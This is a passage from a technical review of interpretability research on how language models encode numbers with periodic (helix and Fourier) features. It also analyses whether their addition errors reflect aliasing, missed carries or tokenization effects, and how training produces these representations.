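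Leaving out the line, which represents magnitude, lowers the effect only from 7.21 to 6.83. But no two operands from 0 to 99 share the same periodic features, so this small drop doesn't show that magnitude hardly matters. Repeating the comparison with operands up to 199 would show how much the model relies on size.

Another limitation is that the measure records only the logit of the correct answer, so a vector that raised "82" and "182" equally would score as well as one that raised "82" alone. The result shows that the helix carries information the model uses to add, but not how well it separates the correct answer from its aliases.

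Ablation, which removes part of an activation instead of replacing it, supports the same conclusion. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix directions from the residual stream at the operand, GPT-J's performance fell about as much as when they removed the whole vector. The helix takes up at most nine of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, so nearly all the operand information that GPT-J uses for addition lies in a very small part of the vector.

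Some other tasks need more than the helix. PCA did better on three of the five that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried: dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. For the division, the helix and the polynomial both scored 4.55, and PCA scored 5.24. A number's approximate size largely determines that answer, so the circles add less.

### Other accounts of the same sums

The Clock account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well. The operand helix works there, but the helix for the sum has a weaker effect at the equals sign than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama also uses other methods, perhaps because it has gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of values entry by entry. They did not test this explanation, and it is not obvious, because the trigonometric identity in the Clock account also requires multiplication.

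Llama 3.1 8B does use periodic features in some form. Feucht and colleagues used the probes they had trained on sums to set the circles in the model's layer 18 activations to the phases of a number they chose. They did this while the model answered questions about cyclic concepts, which the probes had not been trained on, and its answers moved to the chosen number. The probes had therefore found directions that later layers use, even if a helix with four fixed periods only partly describes the answer.

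*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) offers a rival account that starts from the neurons. It studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that they follow no single algorithm. It argues that each model instead has a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each push the output slightly toward the right answer. It is also one of the few studies in this field to use prompts that go beyond two digits, with operands and answers up to 1,000 for Llama 3 8B.

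In that model, 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough to do one arithmetic operation well. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each neuron is active and matched 91% of them to simple patterns. In "226−68=", for example, one neuron is active because the answer, 158, lies between 150 and 180. That neuron raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons are active because the first operand, 226, is even.

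The account was tested by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the type by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The drop was only partial because each answer depends on several types at once. The model failed far more often when the neurons that matched a particular prompt were switched off than when the same number of neurons belonging to other patterns were switched off.

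This account differs from the Clock account on how the model computes, but it implies much the same about aliasing. A neuron for even numbers or for a last digit of 7 responds the same way to 37 and 137, but a neuron for answers between 100 and 150 distinguishes them. The range neurons play the same role as the magnitude component, and the remainder neurons play the same role as the circles.

The two accounts also cover different parts of the model, since Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe the vectors and Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that read them. A neuron that becomes active when a wave of period 10 crosses a threshold will look as if it follows a rule about the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are involved when the model adds numbers, but regard them as only part of a more complex mechanism.

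They also analysed the mistakes of Llama 3 8B, which they thought might fail on some prompts because too few of its rules applied. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more neurons whose rules matched the prompt, on average, but those neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker. This suggests that precision is limited more by a narrow margin between competing answers than by missing rules.

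In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found similarly separate paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how the model adds 36 and 59 using features, which are patterns of activity that respond to recognizable properties of the text. One path uses the numbers' approximate sizes to produce an estimate near 92. A parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together, the paths activate a feature for sums that end in 95, and then the answer, 95.

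The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of selected features. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed, but the approximate path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which is about the right size but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas the same reasoning predicts 92 (from 6 + 6), so the match is not exact. The feature for sums ending in 95 does not distinguish 95 from 195, but the approximate path can settle which is correct.

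An intervention can have the predicted effect even if it doesn't act on the signal a model normally uses. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes cases in which changing a supposed feature alters the output as predicted, but through a spurious pathway. In one case, switching off the carry in two-digit addition should make the model answer 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64. Even if the model answers 81, the researchers may not have found the signal it normally uses for carrying. The evidence for the helix is stronger than a single intervention of this kind because it also includes a shuffled control and a consistent change from layer to layer, but nobody has observed the step that combines the two operands.

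### Filtering out long or short waves

Unlike the experiments described so far, Zhou and colleagues removed the size signal from GPT-2-XL while leaving the last-digit signal in place. They had fine-tuned the model on sums of two numbers up to 260.

The method filters vectors according to their effect on the logits. Every vector that an attention layer or MLP adds to the residual stream raises the logits of some numbers and lowers those of others. Plotted over the numbers from 0 to 520, these changes form a curve made up of waves. The filter replaces the vector with the nearest one whose curve lacks the unwanted waves.

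Zhou and colleagues set the boundary between short and long waves at a period of 520/50, or 10.4, so the waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 count as short. The long waves include those that track approximate size, but also any with periods near 20, 50 or 100. The table shows the model's accuracy on sums it had not seen in training, which was 99.74% without a filter.

| Filtered part of the model | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
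|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The MLPs supply nearly all the information about size, since removing the long waves from attention makes almost no difference. The short waves come mainly from attention, but the MLPs can partly compensate when they are removed there. Accuracy is 78% when the short waves are removed from attention alone and 27% when they are removed from both. In GPT-J, by contrast, the MLPs build the whole helix of the answer, including the circles for the last digit. This may be a real difference between the two models, and the fine-tuning of GPT-2-XL may have contributed to it.

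When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 and 100, all multiples of 10, so the last digit was always right. When they removed the short waves from attention, every error was smaller than 6, so the answer was still approximately right but its last digit was often wrong. For 15 + 93 = 108, removing the long waves would typically give an answer such as 118 or 208, while removing the short waves would give one such as 106 or 111.

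The first result is aliasing. The numbers 108, 118 and 208 have the same phases on all the short waves that remain, so without the size signal the model has little information left to tell them apart.

When the filter covers both attention and the MLPs, little information about the sum remains beyond its last digit. The model was right 5.94% of the time. Someone who knew only the last digit of each sum, and always guessed the most common sum with that digit, would be right about 3.8% of the time.

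The aliases in this experiment are 10 apart, while the helix's are 100 apart, because the filter removes the waves near period 100 along with the size signal. A filter that removed only periods well above 100 would be a closer test of the helix. With that filter, if the model has a working circle of period 100, it should get the last two digits right and the hundreds wrong.

The experiment shows what happens when the model loses its magnitude signal, but the researchers removed that signal deliberately. Without the filter, the same model gets 99.74% of its sums right, even though they run up to 520, which is more than five turns of the period-100 circle. Its magnitude signal is evidently good enough to pick the right alias within that range. The filter also changes every layer at once, which may put the model into states that never occur in normal use.

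The result also may not apply directly to large numbers, for two reasons. First, the filter acts on waves in the logits, so it shows how the model confuses possible answers rather than the numbers it reads. Second, every operand and answer was a single token, whereas a long number may have separate circles for each token. Aliasing would occur without the filter only if the magnitude signal became too weak on its own while the circles stayed readable.

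### Repairing the pattern

If models depend on the wave pattern, restoring it where it is faulty should prevent some errors. Kadlčík and colleagues tried this in Llama 3 1B. They kept their sine-wave probe fixed and adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers it had decoded incorrectly (0, 4, 977 and 999) until it decoded them correctly. This moved those embeddings towards the pattern of the other numbers.

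In additions involving one of the four numbers, the repair cut the error rate from 17.6% to 13.0%, or by about a quarter. In multiplications it cut the rate from 8.5% to 7.7%, or by about a tenth. Most of the errors remained, so the irregular embeddings were at most part of the problem. Kadlčík and colleagues describe an experiment on so few numbers as anecdotal in scale.

They also counted how many of the models' errors involved an operand that the probe misreads:

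| Model | Addition errors | Subtraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 39.12% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21.34% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 41.22% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 4.61% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1.24% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.01% | 0.00% |

These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often the misread numbers occur in the problems. This can be calculated for Llama 3 1B, because the addition problems used operands from 1 to 499 and 4 is the only misread number in that range. The number 4 occurs in 0.40% of the problems but in 4.61% of the errors, a rate more than eleven times as high.

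The subtraction problems used numbers up to 999, so they could include 4, 977 and 999. At least one of these three numbers appears in 0.60% of the problems but only 0.39% of the errors. An irregular embedding is therefore associated with extra errors in addition but not in subtraction. The high shares for the OLMo models may be partly because the probe misreads many numbers in them, so more errors would involve a misread number by chance.

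Štefánik and colleagues intervened later in the computation, on the model's representation of the answer. For each number from 0 to 999, they constructed a vector that their sine-wave probe reads as that number. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed its activation with the vector for the right one:

new activation = α · old activation + (1 − α) · vector for the right answer

When α is 1, the activation is unchanged, and when α is 0, the constructed vector replaces it completely. Across three models, this steering corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors.

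Both figures are for the best layer and the best value of α at that layer. More importantly, the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the vector, so the method can't correct a calculation whose result is unknown. Its success shows that later layers respond to the directions the probe reads, but not that a blurred wave pattern caused the errors, because supplying the right answer in a readable form could help correct them whatever their cause.

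Comparing two probes gives better evidence that the wave pattern itself matters. In all but four of the combinations of model, layer and operation, vectors built with the stricter, single-wave probe corrected more errors than vectors built with the older probe.

Štefánik and colleagues also found that the right answer is often present inside the model before it gives a wrong one. In Llama 3.2 3B, a probe could read the correct result at some layer in 26.3% of the multiplication errors and 94.4% of the division errors. Because each layer had its own probe, some of these matches may be luck. But certain layers seemed to spoil results that could be read one layer earlier, so the researchers tried deleting such layers one at a time.

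Deleting one of them raised the model's accuracy in multiplication from 90.38% to 92.91%, while the other two deletions did not improve it. In division, all three deletions tested cut errors, by between 27% and 64%, although the model had started with an accuracy of only 5.9%. At least some of this model's errors therefore arise after it has already represented the right answer, and a more precise code for the operands would not prevent those.

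## Whether real addition errors look like aliasing

When Zhou and colleagues filtered the size signal out of GPT-2-XL, the model began to confuse aliases, but the filter caused those errors. Errors made by unmodified models are better evidence, as long as the possible causes produce different kinds of error.

| Cause | Typical error | Where it should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Aliasing | A full repeat of the code: ±100 for the helix, ±1,000 if a circle of period 1,000 extends it | Any sum |
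| A weak coarse circle | ±10, because only the circle of period 100 separates numbers ten apart | Any sum |
| A missed carry | 10 too low between digits, 1,000 too low between three-digit pieces | Only where a carry was due |
| A false carry | 10 or 1,000 too high | Only where no carry was due |
| A misread digit | One wrong digit, in any place and by any amount | Any sum |
| Noise on a number line | A few units in either direction | Any sum |

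The size of an error is rarely enough to identify its cause. For example, an answer that is 10 too low could come from a weak coarse circle, a missed carry or a misread tens digit.

### GPT-J's errors of ten

GPT-J gave wrong answers to about 1,950 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and more than half of those answers were still numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these numbers were exactly 10 too low 45.7% of the time and exactly 10 too high 27.9% of the time.

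Of the wrong numbers GPT-J gives, 73.6% differ from the correct sum by one step in the tens place. Noise on a number line doesn't explain this, because it would make errors of 1 or 2 more common than errors of 10. Randomly misreading a digit doesn't explain it either, because a digit replaced at random with one of the other nine is next to the original only 20% of the time.

Aliasing could have appeared in this test, because each possible sum except 99 has exactly one alias among the other possible sums, such as 182 for 82 or 37 for 137. But at least 73.6% of the wrong numbers were errors of 10, so at most 26.4% were errors of 100. Four ideal circles without a magnitude component would make errors of 100 more common than errors of 10, so GPT-J must have some other signal that indicates which hundred the answer is in.

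Missed carries are harder to rule out, because they also produce answers that are 10 too low. In 37 + 45, a model that drops the carry from 7 + 5 answers 72. Kantamneni and Tegmark reasoned that if this were the cause, the last digits of the operands would add up to 10 or more whenever the answer was 10 too low. They used a chi-squared test to check whether carries were more common among these errors than among GPT-J's other errors, by more than chance would usually produce. The test found no significant difference at the usual 5% threshold.

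The null result came from a fair amount of data. The shares above imply at least 445 errors of −10 and more than 500 others, enough that a gap of about six percentage points would have been significant. If missed carries caused all the errors of −10, every one of those problems would need a carry, compared with 45% of all the problems in the test. Missed carries can't explain most of those errors, though they might explain a small share.

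This result fits the helix account, in which two-digit sums need no carry from the ones to the tens. Kantamneni and Tegmark had considered that the model might either fail to carry while building the helix for the sum or make a mistake when turning that helix into logits. They took the test as evidence for the second explanation. The test doesn't rule out a third, that the model builds the helix without carrying but places the sum slightly wrong on the helix's coarsest circle.

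### Peaks every ten and a wave of period 200

GPT-J's final logits show why its wrong answers are usually off by 10. Across the tokens from 0 to 198, the logits have a clear period of 10. When the right answer is 108, the tokens "98" and "118" also get high logits, and a small disturbance is enough to put one of them first. The peaks show that the model computes the last digit more reliably than the tens. They don't show whether the weak part is the circle of period 100 or the magnitude component, since both help to separate 98 from 108.

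Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to the logits for each problem and almost always found a negative slope, which means the model tends to give smaller answers higher logits. This explains why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10.

They also use the slope to explain why GPT-J makes most of its mistakes on large operands, but that explanation seems incomplete. A constant slope gives the answer ten below the right one the same advantage whether the sum is 40 or 180. For GPT-J to fail more often on large sums, the slope must get steeper or the peak at the right answer must stand out less.

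The signal that separates the hundreds may be in the neurons that write the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the 693 neurons with the largest direct effect on the logits and calculated which number tokens each one raises or lowers. Most of the neurons did this periodically, often with the same period they read from the helix. The researchers were surprised that a period of 200 was also common, and suggest that it may separate 0–99 from 100–198.

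A wave of period 200 would have this effect on the errors. Numbers that differ by 100 are on opposite sides of its circle, while numbers that differ by 10 are only 18° apart. Adding this wave to the helix would extend the range of the code from 100 to 200, enough for every sum in the test. But the possible answers cover only about one turn of the wave, so a step at 100 would produce a similar spectrum. In either case, the signal prevents aliasing among answers up to 198 but is little evidence of whether larger answers alias.

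### Multiples of ten in older models

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five models released between 2021 and 2023. They used operands up to 260 and five wordings, such as "Put together 15 and 93." GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, could not do the task without examples, so their prompts began with four solved problems, while the other three models got no examples.

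| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Share of errors that are multiples of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4 | 93% |
| Phi-2 | 4 | 73% |
| PaLM-2 | 0 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 100% |

When these models got an answer wrong, they almost always still got the last digit right. Errors of random size would leave the last digit right only about 10% of the time. By contrast, a GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch, which had no clear short periods, never missed by more than 2, as we would expect from noise on a number line.

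Zhou and colleagues infer from the closed models' errors that Fourier features are probably critical in those models too. The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because an error that is a multiple of 10 can come from aliasing, a weak coarse circle, a carrying mistake or a misread digit. If a model misread one digit of a three-digit answer, with each place equally likely, two thirds of its errors would be multiples of 10, which is close to Phi-2's 73%. The higher shares show that models get the last digit wrong less often than the others, but they don't separate errors of 10 from errors of 100, so they don't show how often aliasing occurs. The 100% figures may also come from only a few errors, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do well on sums this small.

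These results describe how earlier models failed at sums that later models rarely get wrong, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since had to use harder problems to collect enough errors.

### Errors that resemble the right answer as text

Addition gets harder with more operands. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 addition problems, each with seven operands and a sum below 1,000, so every number fit in a single token. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight operands, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834.

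Levy and Geva conclude that the model handles numbers digit by digit. Their data are evidence against a plain number line, but errors in a single digit are weaker evidence for digit-by-digit handling than they seem. Changing a number by 10 changes only its tens digit, unless that digit passes from 0 to 9 or back, which happens about one time in ten. Aliases and errors from a weak coarse circle therefore also look similar to the right answer when written in digits.

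The sizes of the digit changes would be more informative. Noise on a circle should usually move a digit by one step, whereas a digit misread at random should move by one step only a fifth of the time. The example of 633 for 833, a change of two steps, fits random misreading better than slight noise on a circle.

Carry errors are also harder to rule out here than in GPT-J's two-number sums. With seven random last digits, the ones column adds up to 31.5 on average, so the model usually has to carry 2, 3 or 4. A carry that is one too small or too large makes the answer 10 too low or too high, and both mistakes are possible in nearly every problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test can't be applied in its simple form because hardly any problems lack a carry.

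An intervention by Levy and Geva shows that a fault in one digit's circle can produce this kind of error, changing that digit and leaving the others intact. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375+0=", which the model normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3 they reversed the two directions of one digit's circle, which should move that digit by half a turn, for example changing 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the hundreds and ones, compared with 0.1% expected from a random number token. About half the answers were close to the intended number. The low exact scores suggest that the model also keeps the number in other forms.

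Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. It was wrong for 6% of the pairs that differed in the ones, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. Pairs that differ only in the hundreds, such as 237 and 837, are the helix's aliases. The model still got 92% of them right, so it clearly uses more than the four circles. But these pairs were the hardest, when they should have been the easiest because they are farthest apart on a number line. This is a modest sign that shared phases make numbers harder to compare. The tens results point the other way, because a weak coarse circle should have made those pairs difficult.

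In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate how similar two numbers are, for all pairs from 0 to 999. Distance in value, on a roughly logarithmic scale, explained 61% of the variation in the ratings on its own. Edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other, explained 21% on its own. Together, the two measures explained 73%. When the prompt marked the numbers as integers, the share explained by edit distance alone fell to 16%.

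The next experiment tested whether this mixture leads to wrong decisions. A model needs a compound at about 785 parts per million and has to choose between a test tube at 685 and one at 791. The second tube is closer in value, but 685 shares more digits with the target.

| Model | Wrong choices, three digits | Wrong choices, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
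| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

The design has an unintended link to aliasing, although these are not addition errors. Marjieh and colleagues made the wrong option by lowering the first digit by one, so in the three-digit problems it is always 100 below the target and has the same phase as the target on all four circles. In a five-digit example, Llama splits the target 25337 into "253" and "37" and the wrong option 15337 into "153" and "37", so the first pieces again differ by 100 and the last pieces are identical.

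The experiment therefore can't distinguish a preference for similar text from confusion between aliases. Changing a different digit would help. If 735 replaced 685 as the wrong option, it would still share two digits with 785 but be on the opposite side of the period-100 circle. Wrong choices should then be about as common as before if the cause is a preference for similar text, and much rarer if the cause is aliasing.

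### When the answer and the operands line up differently

GPT-4o was so accurate on simple sums that Levy and Geva had it add 15 numbers at a time, and most of its errors were again multiples of 10. When they used longer numbers instead, errors in multiples of 100 and 1,000 also appeared. Aliasing at 1,000 would produce errors like these, but so would a wrong digit or a mistake in carrying between pieces of a number.

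Changing how a tokenizer splits long numbers can help separate these causes, because it changes the tokens without changing the values. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eight solved examples, then asked them to add two numbers of seven to nine digits. The tokenizer normally splits numbers starting from the left, but adding commas makes it split them at the thousands and millions.

| Model (March 2023) | Without commas | With commas |
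|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Other separators, such as "#" or "$", worked about as well as commas. Adding tokens without changing where the numbers were split did not help, so the gain did not come from extra computation steps. A model could also recover most of the lost accuracy by repeating the problem with commas before answering.

Nearly all of the accuracy loss was in problems whose answer has more digits than either operand. On a larger set of problems without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these right. It almost always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The errors in the fourth digit ranged from small to large, with off-by-one errors only slightly more common than others.

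Singh and Strouse call the pattern surprising and suspect that the pieces of the answer and the operands are out of line. Working through their example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, shows how this could single out the fourth digit. The pieces are:

- "830", "208" and "0" for the first operand
- "352", "945" and "6" for the second operand
- "118", "315" and "36" for the answer

The first pieces of the operands add up to 1,182, and a carry from the second pieces makes it 1,183. Only "118" fits into the first piece of the answer, so the 3 goes in the second piece, "315", where the model must combine it with the first two digits of a different sum. A model that works out the second piece of the answer from the second pieces of the operands will get the 15 right but have no reliable way to produce the 3. This explanation is incomplete, because the seventh digit of the answer crosses a boundary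 in the same way, but the model gets it wrong less consistently.

Errors in the answer's fourth digit look like aliasing, but aliasing in the number code can't be their main cause. The fourth digit is the hundreds digit of the second piece, so an error there alone turns "315" into something like "415" or "815", which have the same phases as "315" on the helix's four circles. However, these errors mostly vanish when the answer has the same length as an operand or when commas line the pieces up. Aliasing wouldn't vanish when the cuts move, because the pieces still come from the same set of tokens with the same periods. At most, shared phases could explain why the last two digits of the piece are often correct when the model lacks the information for the first.

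### Telling a missed carry from an alias at 1,000

The errors that remained after Singh and Strouse set these problems aside are more relevant to the question of 1,000. With commas, GPT-3.5 missed 25 of 1,300 problems. In 24 of those 25, a digit was off by one, always the last digit of a piece. Without commas, it missed 56 of the 900 problems whose answer was as long as an operand. In 53 of those 56, a digit was off by one, and in 51 of the 53 it was the last digit of a piece.

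When commas split a number into three-digit pieces, an error of one in a piece changes the answer by 1, 1,000 or 1,000,000. An error of 1,000 is consistent with either a missed carry between pieces or a code for the whole number that repeats every 1,000.

Writing the numbers without commas helps distinguish the two explanations. An eight-digit answer such as 12345678 is split into "123", "456" and "78", so a carrying mistake between pieces changes the answer by 100 or 100,000. A code that repeats every 1,000 should still produce errors of 1,000, which would appear in the middle of the second piece. At most two of the 53 errors can be of that kind. The errors match the boundaries between pieces, which favours a fault in handling the pieces over an alias of the whole number. The evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because more than half of these problems have nine-digit answers, which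 split at the thousands with or without commas.

Carrying may not be the cause of errors that follow the cuts between pieces, since a slightly imprecise code for each piece could also turn "456" into "455" or "457". Singh and Strouse found no link between accuracy and the number of carries in a problem, but they counted carries in every column, and only those that cross from one piece to another matter here. They also report errors in both directions but don't separate them by whether a carry was due.

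A sharper test would use pairs of problems with the same answer, one with a carry between the pieces and one without:

- 123,456 + 234,321 = 357,777 needs no carry into the thousands
- 123,789 + 233,988 = 357,777 needs one, because 789 + 988 = 1,777

If the model confuses 357,777 with its neighbours at a distance of 1,000, it should answer 356,777 and 358,777 about equally often on both problems. If it misses carries, it should answer 356,777 only on the second problem. If it adds false carries, it should answer 358,777 only on the first. Blurred pieces would produce both errors on both problems, as aliasing does, but moving the cuts between pieces in longer numbers would distinguish the two causes.

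Another check is whether errors depend on the size of the lower pieces. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B keeps a graded estimate of what the lower columns contribute to the next one. If errors come from a rough estimate of this kind, they should cluster where the lower pieces add up to nearly 1,000 or just over it, a pattern that aliasing gives no reason to expect. For example, errors should be more common when the lower pieces are 499 and 500 than when they are 200 and 300.

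### Long addition in models from 2025

Kreitner and colleagues measured how well eight large models from 2025 add and subtract numbers with up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. They told the models not to use tools, but could not check whether the closed models complied. They also tested seven of the models with little or no written reasoning.

They report the share of exact answers and a second score, roughly the fraction of 15 digits that are right before the first error. Since an exact answer scores 100%, the two figures together give the average score of the wrong answers. The last column converts that average into a number of digits.

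| Model, with little or no reasoning | Exact answers | Digit score | Correct leading digits in an average wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 99.6% | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 93.7% | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 94.1% | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 92.8% | 11.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 70.2% | 89.6% | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 87.5% | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.0% | 79.1% | 8.7 |

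GPT-5 reached 98.4% when allowed as much reasoning as it could use, but it wrote an average of 3,779 tokens per problem instead of 21. Reasoning may also partly explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead in the table, since it wrote about 108 tokens per problem even at its lowest setting, while most of the others wrote between 12 and 22.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers are typically correct until around the fifteenth digit. Errors this late rule out a single number line as the source of the answers, because a line accurate to 1% would already fail at the second or third digit. They look more like a rounding problem than any of the causes in the table of predictions.

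For the other models, an average of 9 to 11 correct digits could come from a mix of large and tiny errors, and the scores combine all operand lengths. The scores therefore can't show whether errors of exactly 100 or 1,000 are common, or whether they become more common as numbers grow. The benchmark's code is public, so researchers could rerun it on newer models, record the sign and size of each error, and sort the errors by operand length and by the carries between pieces.

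## Training runs that show where the periods come from

Probes and error counts show what a trained model does with numbers, but not why it formed circles. Its training mixed ordinary text, code and arithmetic under one tokenizer, and repeating that training with one of these changed would be expensive. Researchers can instead train several small models that differ in only one respect, such as the text, the tokenizer or the number base, and check which ones develop periodic features.

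### Addition with and without pretrained embeddings

Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2-XL from random starting values on the same 27,400 addition problems they had used to fine-tune the pretrained model. The copy went through the problems 500 times and the pretrained model 50 times. On unseen problems, the pretrained model got 99.74% right and the copy 94.44%. The copy had no peaks at short periods in its number embeddings or logits. In the copy, one MLP, in layer 40 of 48, effectively determined the answer, and most errors were off by one.

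So learning to add is not enough to make a network build circles, at least when every number is a single token. The copy seems to have used something like a very accurate number line. If its errors followed a bell curve, a score of 94.44% would mean a typical error of about a quarter of a unit on a line that runs to 520. In GPT-J, adding two positions on the fitted line gave a typical error of 2.2.

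In a second experiment, GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from scratch. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the pretrained model's token embeddings, froze them and trained all the other layers from random values. The model learned much faster and reached 100% accuracy in all five runs, each with different random starting values.

The experiment shows that the advantage of pretraining comes from the embeddings, but not that it comes from their periodic features. Pretrained embeddings also encode the approximate size of each number and the meaning of the words in the questions. Repeating the training with the short-period components filtered out of the frozen embeddings would show how much of the gain depends on those components.

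### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues looked for the part of ordinary text that produces the circles. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, using Llama 3's tokenizer. In each run they removed one kind of information about numbers, then tested how well a linear probe could read the last digit from the number embeddings.

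| Change to the training | κ for division by 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (context of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 number tokens visible together | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Only 1 number token visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for those of other documents | 28.8 |
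| Every number replaced at random | chance |

Swapping kept the numbers in a realistic order but broke their connection to the surrounding words. Random replacement removed every connection between a number and its surroundings because it drew each number independently. Common numbers stayed as common as before.

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after all these changes, even random replacement. The model needs only the frequencies of the numbers to produce them, and those frequencies have the same peaks, probably because people favour round numbers. For a number's last digit to be readable, the model also has to learn which words and other numbers that number appears with.

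The run with only one number token visible at a time gave perhaps the most surprising result, a κ of 45.0%, because that model could not have learned from written sums. Words alone therefore carry some information about last digits. The swapped run shows that sequences of numbers do too, although less. Neither run's κ was close to the 85.4% reached with unchanged text.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical account of how such patterns become waves. The embeddings vary in waves if how often two items occur together depends only on the distance between them. A Fourier coefficient of the co-occurrence pattern sets the strength of each wave. The researchers found that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance for calendar dates and historical years.

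If the co-occurrence of numbers declined smoothly with distance in this way, long waves would have larger coefficients than short ones. For example, if co-occurrence fell to about 37% of its value with every 10 units of distance, the coefficient at period 100 would be 28 times the one at period 10. That could help produce a magnitude component, but it would not explain peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Those would need an additional regularity, such as a tendency for multiples of ten to appear together.

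The optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights) and the network's architecture also affect κ. When Fu and colleagues replaced Muon, the optimizer in these runs, with the more common AdamW, the transformer's κ on unchanged text fell from 85.4% to 72.1%. Mamba-2, a different kind of network, did slightly better with AdamW. The LSTM that had stayed at chance reached 39% after the researchers added residual connections like those of a transformer.

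When fine-tuned on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the transformer trained on unchanged text learned much faster than the one trained with random replacement. As with the frozen embeddings, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the circles, because random replacement had removed everything the model could learn about what numbers mean.

### Addition in one token or several

Fu and colleagues then trained the same kind of transformer from scratch on addition alone, in two versions. In one, the operands had one to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into pieces of up to three digits. In the other, the operands and the answer were all at most 999, so each was a single token. There are only about 500,000 such problems, and the model went through them roughly 1,000 times. They trained each version twice with Muon and twice with AdamW.

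In all the nine-digit runs, the models learned steadily, reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen problems, and developed sharp peaks and near-perfect probe scores for periods 2, 5 and 10. A circular probe for the last digit was right for 84% of the number tokens.

When each number was a single token, the outcome depended on the optimizer and the seed. Training with Muon produced peaks at periods unrelated to 10. Fu and colleagues report in a companion article that one of two AdamW runs suddenly began to solve unseen problems after more than 1.5 billion tokens, while the other never did. The linear probes stayed near chance, and a circular probe on one of these models scored 11%, against 10% for guessing. The successful run is further evidence that a network can learn single-token addition without readable circles for periods 2, 5 and 10.

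### Why a piece rewards periods that divide 1,000

The explanation lies in what the model has to write at each step. When a number consists of three-digit pieces, each piece of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1,000

Here a and b are the matching pieces of the operands, and the carry is 0 or 1. For 457,812 + 268,395, the calculation runs from right to left:

- The lower pieces give 812 + 395 = 1,207. The model has to write 207 and carry 1.
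- The upper pieces give 457 + 268 + 1 = 726.

The answer is 726,207. The sum of the lower pieces passed 1,000 and wrapped round.

A circle whose period divides 1,000 handles this wrap automatically. On the circle of period 10, 812 is at 72° and 395 is at 180°. The angles add up to 252°, the position of both 207 and 1,207. Likewise, on the circle of period 1,000, 292.32° and 142.2° add up to 434.52°, which is the same position as 74.52°.

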